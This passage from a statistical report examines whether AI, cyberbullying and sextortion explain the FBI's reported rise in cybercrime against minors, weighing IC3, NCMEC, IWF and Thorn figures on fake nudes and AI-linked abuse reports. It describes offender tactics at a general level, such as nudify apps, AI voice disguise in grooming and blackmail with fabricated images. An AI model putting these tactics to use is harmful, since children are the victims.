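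The school supplement to the National Crime Victimization Survey is at the other extreme. *New Data Show Growth in Online Bullying* (2019), from IES, the US Education Department's research arm, reports that 20 percent of students were bullied in the 2016–17 school year, and that 15 percent of those students were bullied online or by text. That works out to 3 percent of all students, though the 15 percent could be mistaken for that share.

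| Survey | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinduja and Patchin | At least one act from a list | nearly 90% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2025 | Cyberbullying, ever | 58% |
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2025 | Cyberbullying, past 30 days | 33% |
| CDC, 2023 | Electronic bullying, past 12 months | 16% |
| Crime survey's school supplement, 2016–17 | Bullying online or by text, one school year | 3% |

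Because these rates measure such different things, only each survey's own trend is useful, and the two best series disagree.

The Center's series may show a real increase in milder or briefer bullying that CDC's definition excludes. Students may also use the word "cyberbullying" more loosely than they once did, which would raise the Center's rates more than CDC's because CDC tells students what to count. The threefold rise in students who admit bullying others fits either explanation. Cyberbullying in a broad sense has probably become more common, but there is little evidence that repeated, one-sided cyberbullying has increased.

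Milder cyberbullying can still do serious harm. *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids* (Galoustian, 2025) reports that the overall amount of cyberbullying mattered most for students' trauma symptoms, accounting for 32 percent of the variation. Exclusion was associated with as much trauma as explicit threats. The study measured only an association, but if the finding is right, the FBI's categories, which depend on threats and repeated messages, are a poor guide to which bullying hurts most.

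### Fake nudes of classmates

Nudify apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, have changed bullying the most. A student who wanted to humiliate a classmate with a nude image once needed a real one or some skill at editing. Now a yearbook portrait is enough, so teenagers can become targets even if they have never taken or sent an intimate picture.

In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, about one in 17 said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and about one in eight teenagers knew someone it had happened to. The first figure is based on only about 70 reports, and it could be too low because some victims never learn that the image exists. In its next survey, Thorn (2026) found that nearly half of teenagers had experienced some kind of sexual interaction online, but that category also includes sharing real nudes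 and sexual extortion, so the figure is little help in estimating how common fake nudes are.

No long series tracks these images, but their use among schoolmates has almost certainly grown, because the apps became cheap and easy to use only in the past few years. The bullying surveys may not measure it well, because they define bullying as something done "over and over again". A boy who makes one image and sends it to one group chat does not meet that definition, even if the whole school sees it the same day.

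American juvenile courts usually keep their cases confidential, and one of the clearest public outcomes comes from Spain. In September 2023, parents in the town of Almendralejo discovered that fake nudes of their daughters were circulating in WhatsApp groups. The girls' schoolmates had made the images from photos on social media. In July 2024, a juvenile court in Badajoz convicted 15 minors of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offenses against the victims' moral integrity. The court gave each a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology.

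The court treated the images as child abuse material, and US federal law can treat a fake sexual image of an identifiable child the same way. So this kind of bullying is much closer to the FBI's work than insults or exclusion, and a family that reported it to IC3 would be reporting a possible federal crime. If the analyst added the Crimes Against Children tag, the case might look like sexual exploitation by an adult, because the tables do not separate the two.

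Many victims may not tell anyone. Thorn found that preteens were less likely than in past years to tell someone or get in-person support after a sexual experience online, often because they feared shame and judgment. Many young people now ask AI chatbots for advice instead.

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made fakes. (NCMEC's service of the same name is separate.) If the person is a minor, the crime includes publishing an image to humiliate or harass them, which closely describes this form of bullying. The act also gave platforms that host users' content a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission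 enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties from companies that ignore it. The act doesn't prohibit making an image or offering a nudify app, so it applies only once someone publishes or threatens to publish the result. The platforms' duties began too late to affect the complaints IC3 received in 2025.

### Cyberbullying as a driver of complaints

Cyberbullying is the weakest of the three drivers the FBI gives for the rise. Harassment and threats together account for only about an eighth of the growth in complaints from people under 20 between 2024 and 2025. That share includes complaints about stalkers and former partners, as well as complaints from 18- and 19-year-olds, so bullying between schoolmates must have contributed less.

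The rise in cyberbullying measured by the surveys is also too slow to explain the increase in complaints. Harassment complaints from people under 20 more than doubled in a single year, even after correction for missing ages, while the steeper of the two surveys rose by less than a quarter in two years. Most of the extra complaints must have another cause, such as a greater willingness to report or a change in how analysts sort them. A small change in reporting would be enough, since minors filed only one harassment complaint in all of 2025 for every 6,000 or so teenagers who experience cyberbullying in a given month, at the Center's rate.

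The FBI may have been thinking of something other than the complaints it received, such as what its agents hear from schools and parents. The Center's surveys and the spread of fake nudes give its claim some support as a description of young people's lives online, but there is very little evidence that it explains the rise in reported cybercrime against minors.

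## What the FBI said about AI

The FBI does not attribute the rise in cybercrime against minors to artificial intelligence. The report's page on minors doesn't mention AI, and neither does its passage on sextortion, even though the revealing picture some offenders claim to have could be an AI fake.

The FBI covers AI in a separate chapter of the report. According to KTVU, this is the first annual report in which the bureau has detailed losses to AI-related scams. Apart from its tables, the chapter is about fraud.

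### A chapter about fraud

The FBI begins by calling AI a tool that people can use for legitimate or criminal purposes. It points out that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, but that convincing fakes are now much easier to make, often in large quantities. It then describes four kinds of fraud.

In business email compromise, criminals pose as executives or suppliers to get a company to send them money. They can use chat tools to write the emails and a cloned voice to back them up by phone. Businesses reported losing more than $30 million to such scams involving AI. Romance scams with a likely AI connection cost victims over $19 million. The FBI puts "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a copy of a relative's voice to plead for money, in the same category as romance scams. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams. In employment fraud, job applicants disguise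 their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's network. Losses came to almost $13 million.

Investment fraud caused far larger losses than the other three. It accounted for $632 million, or 71 percent, of all losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to fake celebrity endorsements.

The FBI's account of AI leaves out sextortion, grooming and bullying, although its tables show many complaints in related categories. Extortion is the second most common crime type among complaints that mention AI, with 1,764, and Harassment/Stalking is fifth, with 763. Business email compromise has only 135. The FBI seems to have chosen its examples by the amount of money lost, since the business email compromise complaints involved ten times the losses of the extortion complaints.

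The chapter's links lead to one reference to sextortion, in the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a public warning from December 2024 about AI that produces text, images, audio or video. One of the warning's 17 examples is the use of fake pornographic photos of a victim to demand payment. The FBI doesn't say there whether the victims include children.

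### The figures on AI and minors

People aged 17 or younger filed 355 complaints with the AI Related tag in 2025, with losses of $126,391. The table compares this age group with other groups. Each share is one FBI figure divided by another.

| Complaints | Total | Mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17 or younger | 13,168 | 355 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Aged 60 or over | 201,266 | 3,143 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
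| All ages | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Crimes Against Children tag | 7,239 | 214 | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Extortion, all ages | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Harassment/Stalking, all ages | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Investment, all ages | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |

Minors mentioned AI slightly more often than complainants in general, and considerably more often than people aged 60 or over. Teenagers are probably quicker than older people to recognize or suspect AI, so the difference doesn't show that offenders use it more against the young.

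For all ages, the average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. For minors, it was only $356, about a third of the $986 average across all their complaints. Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI losses across all ages, and few teenagers have savings to invest.

The 214 complaints tagged both AI and Crimes Against Children involved losses of $9,866, an average of $46 each. Adults filed some of them, but even if minors had filed all 214, that would leave 141 of the 355 AI-related complaints from minors without the Crimes Against Children tag. If minors filed the same share of the 214 as they did of all complaints with that tag, they filed about 154. The remaining 200 or so AI-related complaints from minors, more than half, would then be about fraud, harassment, stolen accounts and other matters.

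The FBI doesn't divide the 355 complaints by crime type. If the rates for all ages applied, roughly 100 would be about extortion and fewer than 40 about harassment or stalking. These are guesses, because a teenager's extortion complaint may be more or less likely to involve AI than an adult's.

The crime types in the AI table add up to only 13,496 complaints, so 8,868 of the complaints that mention AI, or 40 percent, have no listed type. A better benchmark for a single crime type is therefore the share of complaints with a listed type that mention AI, which is 1.8 percent, rather than the 2.2 percent for all complaints. Extortion, at 2.0 percent, is close to that average, while harassment is at about twice the average and investment fraud at more than three times. Fake images made to humiliate someone could explain the harassment figure, but the FBI gives no details of those complaints.

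Taken at face value, these numbers mean that AI played a very small part in the rise. If minors' complaints grew by 74 percent in 2025, as those from everyone under 20 did, the increase would be about 5,600 complaints. Even if all 355 complaints tagged as involving AI happened only because of it, they would explain only about 6 percent of the increase. For AI to account for half, about 2,800 complaints would have to involve it, which would mean the tag missed seven out of every eight.

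### What the tag measures

The tag could well miss that many, because it records only whether a complaint refers to AI, not whether the offender used it. The FBI accurately heads its tables "AI References", but overstates what the tag shows by titling the chapter "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime". In the text, it sometimes describes fraud as "involving AI" and sometimes as having a "likely" or "reported" AI connection.

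The FBI's AI count is more likely to include sextortion that uses fake pictures of victims than sextortion that uses fake people to deceive them. Grooming depends on fake people. Suppose a stranger blackmails a boy for money with a nude photo that has the boy's face on it. If the boy has never taken a nude photo, he knows this one is fake and probably says so in his complaint. Now suppose the offender instead poses as a girl the boy's age, using photos and messages produced by AI, and blackmails him with a real picture he sent her. This is also sextortion that relied on AI, but the boy has no way of knowing that, so his complaint doesn't mention AI and the count would leave it out.

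IC3 could also count a complaint as AI-related when the offender didn't use AI. A teenager ashamed of sending a real picture might tell a parent that it is AI-generated, and the parent might repeat that in the complaint. Someone could also mention AI because a scammer was selling a worthless AI product. IC3 doesn't say whether its analysts check for such cases, whether they read every complaint or search for certain words, or how they treat a complaint that describes a "fake nude" without mentioning AI.

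Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment fraud losses. The FBI says this demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". That may be true, but the figures don't demonstrate it. Criminals may have used no AI in much of the remaining fraud, and only evidence from the offenders' side, such as seized devices or chat logs, could show how often they used it. Similarly, offenders may have used AI heavily or not at all in the cases behind the 12,813 complaints involving minors that don't mention it.

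The report's AI chapter lists 7,623 complaints tagged both AI Related and Cryptocurrency, but its cryptocurrency chapter lists 8,712. These numbers should be the same, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference, which is three times the number of AI-related complaints from minors. The FBI may have run the two searches on different dates, and the complaint data may have changed in between.

The tag also cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not use it in 2023 or 2024. The report on 2026 should allow a first comparison. But people are becoming more familiar with AI, so they may mention it more often even if offenders' use of it has not increased.

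### Warnings about fake images

Outside the annual report, the FBI has linked AI to crimes against children since at least 2023. Its June 2023 warning, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, describes offenders who turn ordinary photos or videos into sexual ones. They usually copy the originals from social media or other public websites, or ask the victim for them. The victims who had reported this to the FBI included minors.

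Some offenders sent the fakes to the victims and demanded money or gift cards. Others demanded real sexual images. The second demand matters particularly for children, because a victim who gives in to a threat based on a fake hands over a real picture. The FBI also named bullying and harassment as motives, so by mid-2023 it had connected AI with two of the three drivers it would name in 2026. It also touched on the third by describing requests for photos.

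According to the same warning, the FBI had seen "an uptick" as of April 2023 in sextortion victims who reported fake images. This is the closest the bureau has come to describing a trend in AI-related crime of this kind. The FBI gave no number and did not introduce the AI tag until the 2025 figures, so nobody outside the bureau can tell whether the uptick meant dozens of cases or thousands. Children who never find out about the images can't file a complaint, and the FBI wrote that many victims learned about them only when someone else told them.

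In a March 2024 IC3 notice, the FBI stressed that the federal ban on producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material includes realistic computer-generated images. It cited a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, North Carolina, who received a 40-year sentence in November 2023 for sexually exploiting a minor and for using a web-based AI tool to turn pictures of clothed children into abuse images. It also cited a Pittsburgh man convicted of possessing pictures that combined child actors' faces with other people's bodies. That case may not have involved AI, since ordinary editing software can produce such pictures.

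The notice also mentioned teenagers who had used AI to make classmates appear nude. The FBI therefore knew of the practice two years before it named cyberbullying as a driver on its page on minors, without mentioning AI. The page is short, and the bureau may have left out methods to concentrate on the crimes.

### What agents have told local media

In December 2025, Derek Hackert of the FBI's El Paso office told a local television station that "AI itself is not the threat" but that criminals can use it to enable and enhance their crimes, according to Hoodline's *AI sextortion creeps are targeting El Paso boys online, FBI warns parents* (2025). He said that many sextortion victims were between 14 and 17. Like the FBI's annual report, Hackert describes AI as something that makes an existing crime easier.

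Another agent, Eric Burns, told a Colorado Springs station that adults who groom children on gaming platforms use AI to make their voices sound like a child's, as reported in Denver7's *FBI warning parents cases of criminals using AI to illegally engage*. Voice is one of the few clues a child has to a stranger's age, and a child who is fooled by a fake one is unlikely to mention AI in any later complaint. The station's headline is about an increase in cases involving AI, but its article says that cases of adults posing as children have become more common and that these adults "sometimes" use AI. Such cases could have increased without AI being the cause.

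The strongest claim appeared shortly before the FBI published its annual report, in Seattle station KIRO 7's *FBI warning about AI-based sexual exploitation scams*. It reported that agents were seeing what the station called a "massive uptick" in criminals using AI to exploit children sexually. Agent Mike Herrington said that AI lets offenders automate their work on a much larger scale than before, and that they use fake images to demand money, to groom a child into producing more material, or simply to distribute them. The article's only figure, nearly 63 million files in reports to NCMEC in 2024, covers child sexual abuse material in general and does not measure how much of it was AI-made.

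These statements help show how offenders use AI, because agents learn things from investigations that victims never knew. They are poor evidence of how often offenders use it, since none of the three agents gave a count and an agent warning parents has a reason to talk about the newest danger.

### Stolen pictures in 2026

Two later FBI actions show that offenders still have plenty of real images to use. IC3's August 2026 warning about stolen intimate images does not mention AI.

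In October, the FBI and French authorities shut down two websites that sold child sexual abuse material, including AI-made fakes, and the French arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them. Johnson (2026) put the fakes in the headline, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*, but the court papers Johnson cites describe sites that advertised hacked, leaked and stolen material. One collection contained images of 315 girls. Some of the sites' material came from victims' social media accounts, and several victims had told police they had been hacked. One man whose collection was for sale had obtained images by extortion as well as by breaking into accounts, and is serving a 30-year sentence. Johnson doesn't say how much of the material was AI-made, but nothing in the account suggests that the business depended on AI.

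## Whether AI plays a larger part than the complaints show

The 355 complaints from minors that mention AI don't reliably show how often offenders use it, because victims often can't tell when it has been used. Most of the evidence from outside the FBI comes from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse. Both believe AI is already making the abuse worse.

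### Why AI could be widening the harm

In September 2025, NCMEC wrote that with AI, "enticement is not always necessary" for sextortion, because an offender can make a sexual image using a child's face from a public social media account or a school's posts.

Many sextortion attempts presumably fail because the child ignores the stranger or refuses to send anything. If offenders no longer need a picture from the child, they can threaten any teenager whose photo is online. In July 2026 the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency warned parents that criminals could very easily turn even everyday photos into lifelike abuse images, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026).

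AI can also help offenders deceive children before any image exists. NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* warns that people can use AI to create fake social media accounts and contact children through them. A chat tool could write fluent messages in a language the offender barely speaks and carry on dozens of slow grooming conversations at once.

Because children would rarely notice, the small number of complaints that mention AI is no evidence for or against this argument.

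### Why older methods may explain most of the rise

Sextortion was already growing quickly before AI images became common. NCMEC's count of financial sextortion rose 149 percent in 2023, when the CyberTipline received only 4,700 reports linked to generative AI. In 2025, AI-linked reports grew about sixfold, even excluding a large batch from Amazon, while reports of financial sextortion grew 37 percent, barely faster than the year before. If fake images had become a major new way to blackmail teenagers, growth in sextortion reports should have sped up more.

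The steady growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is the main cause. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NCMEC was still learning to recognize financial sextortion in 2023, and the crime might have leveled off by 2025 without AI.

Offenders may not need AI often, either. The blackmailer the Associated Press found in Lagos posed as a young woman to get real pictures from his victims. A real picture also makes a stronger threat, because the victim can't honestly deny it. NCMEC's description of financial sextortion in 2025 still centers on boys who send an image to a fake account.

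IWF analysts who handle reports from British children describe the same pattern in *Analysis of Report Remove*, in which criminals approach boys and suggest exchanging nudes, then turn aggressive and demand money once they have the pictures. The analysts add that offenders can now make fake nudes of a child who has shared nothing, but say this has worsened an existing crime.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

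NCMEC's count of AI-linked reports is weaker evidence of AI's role than it first appears. The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, and NCMEC says they contained no actionable information.

Before using material from the public web to train AI models, Amazon compared billions of files with a database of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported each possible match. NCMEC couldn't act on the reports because Amazon didn't disclose where it had found the files, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned images made by AI, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.

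Nearly all of them turned out not to concern abuse images either. Amazon says in its transparency report for 2025 that it filed 1,098,047 reports about training data, of which human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 percent, as false positives. So almost three quarters of the 1.5 million "AI-linked" reports were mistakes by a scanning tool.

In September 2025, NCMEC announced that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, but it did not mention Amazon. One of its senior officials said that the statistics in the announcement, which also covered enticement and trafficking, "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". In January 2026, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that about 380,000 of the 440,419 AI-related reports had come from Amazon.

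In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames much of the confusion on the reporting form's single "Generative AI" checkbox. NCMEC instructs companies to tick it for files believed to be AI-made, but they also tick it when they find an old abuse image in training data, or when a user types a request for abuse images or uploads one to an AI tool. NCMEC replied that it was at an early stage of a multi-year project to allow more detailed reports, but that companies largely decide how much to tell it. Amazon, for example, had not sent the files in question.

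Pfefferkorn is right about the form but goes too far in concluding that there was never a massive increase in AI-made abuse material. The letter relies partly on a remark by the head of the CyberTipline that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". Two months later NCMEC published a breakdown of the year's reports, and roughly 400,000 of them were unrelated to Amazon.

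### What the other 400,000 reports describe

The crimes that minors report to IC3 usually involve someone who has contacted, threatened or humiliated them. Few of NCMEC's AI-linked reports clearly describe anything like that.

| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 | Does it resemble a minor's complaint to IC3? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million | No, and nearly all were false positives |
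| CSAM that companies found in other AI training data | more than 12,000 | No, the images already existed |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 | Only if someone uses the image against the child |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 | Only if the attempt works and someone uses the image against the child |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a prompt | more than 145,000 | Rarely, because the user already had an abuse image |
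| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming | more than 3,000 | Often, though some may involve no real child |
| Some link to AI, but its role is unclear | more than 133,000, later more than 200,000 | Unknown |

NCMEC adds three of these rows together, for a total of more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM. Four fifths of those reports come from the row on altering existing files. This crime has a real victim, because someone is using a record of a child's abuse to make more CSAM. But the abuse may have happened years ago, and the victim may never learn of the new image, so a family is unlikely to file a complaint about it with IC3.

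The about 37,000 reports of generating and possessing images are harder to classify. A man who uploads a neighbor's vacation photo to an AI tool may want the result for himself or may plan to blackmail her, but the company that runs the tool sees only the upload. If he then threatens her through another company's app, that company may report sextortion without knowing how he made the picture. NCMEC could receive both reports and have no way to connect them.

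The closest match is the group of 3,000 reports that includes chat-based grooming. Some of these may not involve a child, because NCMEC has said that people also use AI to simulate explicit chats with a child. Even if all 3,000 involved grooming, the year's reports of online enticement would outnumber them by about 470 to 1.

The breakdown could also miss a great deal. Between January 2023 and the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-made, whereas companies flagged only about 11,000. So although Amazon's use of the checkbox produced far too many reports, other companies left it blank on AI-made files. The makers of nudify apps presumably don't often report their own customers either.

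AI-made images are still a small part of the abuse material that these organizations see. Technology companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files in 2025. The IWF recorded 449,298 abuse images that year, and 4,586 of them, or 1 percent, were AI-generated, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. In the first half of 2026 alone, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images, more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. But an image used for blackmail may never leave a private chat, so counts of images on the open web are weak evidence of how often blackmailers use fakes.

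NCMEC's information about victims also suggests that many AI cases differ from the typical IC3 complaint. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. It says strangers also use such images for sextortion but gives no number for those cases.

### How the same data became a rise of 8,411 percent

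The research institute Childlight presents NCMEC's data very differently. Its *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) gives an 8,411 percent rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally", which matches the increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025.

The 400,000 figure is the 1.5 million reports minus Amazon's 1.1 million. In March 2026, NCMEC gave the total as 1.5 million, with the role of AI unclear in 133,000 reports. The categories other than Amazon's then added up to only about 330,000, leaving some 70,000 reports unexplained. On the current version of its page, NCMEC also gives a total of more than 400,000, doesn't mention Amazon, and raises the number of unclear reports to more than 200,000. The categories now add up to nearly the full total, but AI's role is unknown in half the reports.

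Leaving out Amazon's reports was right, but Childlight's label is still wrong because the 400,000 reports include every kind of link to AI. Only the 182,000 about possessing, generating or trying to generate images come close to fitting the label, and most of those concern people who already had an abuse file.

NCMEC began counting AI-linked reports in January 2023 but did not add a checkbox for AI to its form until that October. Companies had no simple way to flag AI for most of the year, so the starting figure of 4,700 is almost certainly too low, and any percentage increase calculated from it will be very large.

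The growth within 2025 also looks more like a change in reporting than in crime. Excluding Amazon's reports, companies and the public sent between 60,000 and 105,000 AI-linked reports in the first half of the year, depending on whether Amazon's are subtracted from NCMEC's total or from a higher one that The New York Times published. That leaves about 300,000 or more for the second half. Offenders are unlikely to have changed their habits that abruptly, but one or two large companies could easily have started reporting a new kind of case. Reports of online enticement jumped in the same six months, probably for a similar reason.

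Childlight is more careful elsewhere in its index, where it cautions that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). It also proposes separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two. Those categories would help answer this question, since blackmail depends on pictures of an identifiable child.

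### What British children report about fake images

The IWF has figures from children themselves through Report Remove, which it runs with the counseling service Childline. People under 18 in the United Kingdom can use it to ask for help removing a nude or sexual image of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they believe the image is "faked". The term covers pictures made or changed with AI or a nudify tool, but also computer-generated images and ordinary editing.

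In 2025, 397 of the 1,894 reports, or 21 percent, included at least one image that the child believed someone had faked. IWF analysts confirmed that 1,175 of the reports contained illegal images, and 221 of those, or 19 percent, involved suspected fakes.

These shares are far higher than the FBI's, where only 3 percent of IC3 complaints with the Crimes Against Children tag mention AI. The two groups differ in important ways, since everyone who uses Report Remove is worried about an image, and some of the British fakes may not involve AI. Still, a sevenfold gap suggests that many victims don't mention that an image is fake unless a form prompts them.

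If fakes were as common in the 5,200 tagged complaints from American minors as in the British reports, about 1,100 of the complaints would involve them, compared with the 150 or so that probably mention AI. Those 1,100 cases would equal about a fifth of the likely increase in minors' complaints between 2024 and 2025. That share would overstate the effect of fakes if some of the 2024 complaints also involved them, or if some offenders would have found another way to threaten the child. But it would leave out cases in which offenders used AI only to write messages or invent a person.

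The British figures can't show how often blackmailers use fakes. In 2025, 394 of the confirmed reports mentioned sextortion, but the IWF doesn't say how many of them also involved a suspected fake. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 221. If fakes were equally common in reports with and without sextortion, it would be about 74.

The true number may be lower, because most sextortion victims who report are boys, while most AI-made images show girls. Boys made 98 percent of the sextortion reports, and girls appear in 98 percent of the AI-made images that the IWF found online in the first half of 2026 and could classify by age and sex. Most people who make these images seem to be interested in girls, while most blackmailers seem to be interested in boys who might pay. But blackmailers' fakes may differ from those that circulate online, and the IWF doesn't give the sex of the children who reported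 fakes.

Sextortion rose from 23 percent of the service's confirmed reports in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025, which works out to an increase from about 150 reports to 394. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) announced the increase without mentioning AI. In the same release, Childline's director said that more children knew about the service and were willing to ask for help. The IWF had also worked with police and schools to promote it.

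Both kinds of report have continued to rise. Children filed 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The children judged the images to be fake, and IWF analysts confirmed only that they were illegal, although the IWF said in its release that the analysts "confirmed" more AI or otherwise manipulated images in those six months. If the IWF added the question partway through 2025, that year's figure is also too low for a fair comparison.

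Sextortion reports passed their 2025 total in the same six months, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026). Fakes and sextortion grew at broadly similar rates. This could mean that AI is driving the growth in sextortion, but it could also mean that more children are using the service for every kind of problem.

Thorn's survey of young Americans doesn't establish whether AI plays a larger part than the complaints show, because the fake nudes that respondents reported could have come from classmates who made no demands.

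### When a child refuses to send a picture

NCMEC has seen cases in which an offender asked a child for a nude image, the child refused, and the offender then made one with AI. The offender used the fake to blackmail the child for more explicit images.

In these cases the offender first used the older method of finding a child, starting a conversation and asking for a picture, and AI became useful only when the child refused. The refusal might otherwise have ended the matter, so AI probably made the difference between a failed attempt and a crime. That is stronger evidence of AI's effect than a case in which the offender only used it to improve a profile photo.

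NCMEC doesn't say how many such cases it has seen, or how it established that the offenders used AI. The child may know that the picture is fake, but not whether the offender made it with AI or ordinary editing software. To find out, investigators would need the file, the offender's device or the records of the company whose tool made the picture.

The FBI could easily miss AI's role in a case like this. If the child gave in and sent a real picture, the later threats would probably be about that picture. A parent who discovered the messages might describe only the real picture to the FBI, and the complaint would look like ordinary sextortion even though the blackmail had started with a fake.

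### What would settle the question

For cases that involve an image, IC3 could learn a lot by asking on its complaint form whether the victim sent the picture and whether they believe it is real, altered or entirely fake, with "don't know" as an option. Report Remove shows that children can answer this kind of question. The FBI would need to publish the answers separately for sextortion, which the IWF has not done.

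To find out how often offenders use AI for conversations, voices or profile photos, researchers would need evidence from the offenders. Police have seized phones and obtained chat logs in many prosecutions, though the offenders they catch may be less skilled than the rest. Platforms have a broader sample, and Meta, for example, could let outside experts look for AI-made photos and messages in a few hundred randomly chosen accounts that it removed for suspected sextortion.

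A forensic review of IC3 complaints would not need to be very large either. If investigators examined 400 randomly chosen cases and found AI in 20 percent, the true share would probably lie within about four percentage points of that. Around 200 cases from each of two years would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Getting the evidence would be harder, because IC3 doesn't accept attachments. Investigators would have to go back to the families, some of whom would have deleted everything.

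The reviewers would also need to record what the offender had before using AI. If a blackmailer already had a real picture and used a chat tool to write the threat, the crime would very likely have happened without AI. If the blackmailer used a fake picture of a child who had refused to send a real one or had never heard from the offender before, the fake probably made the blackmail possible.
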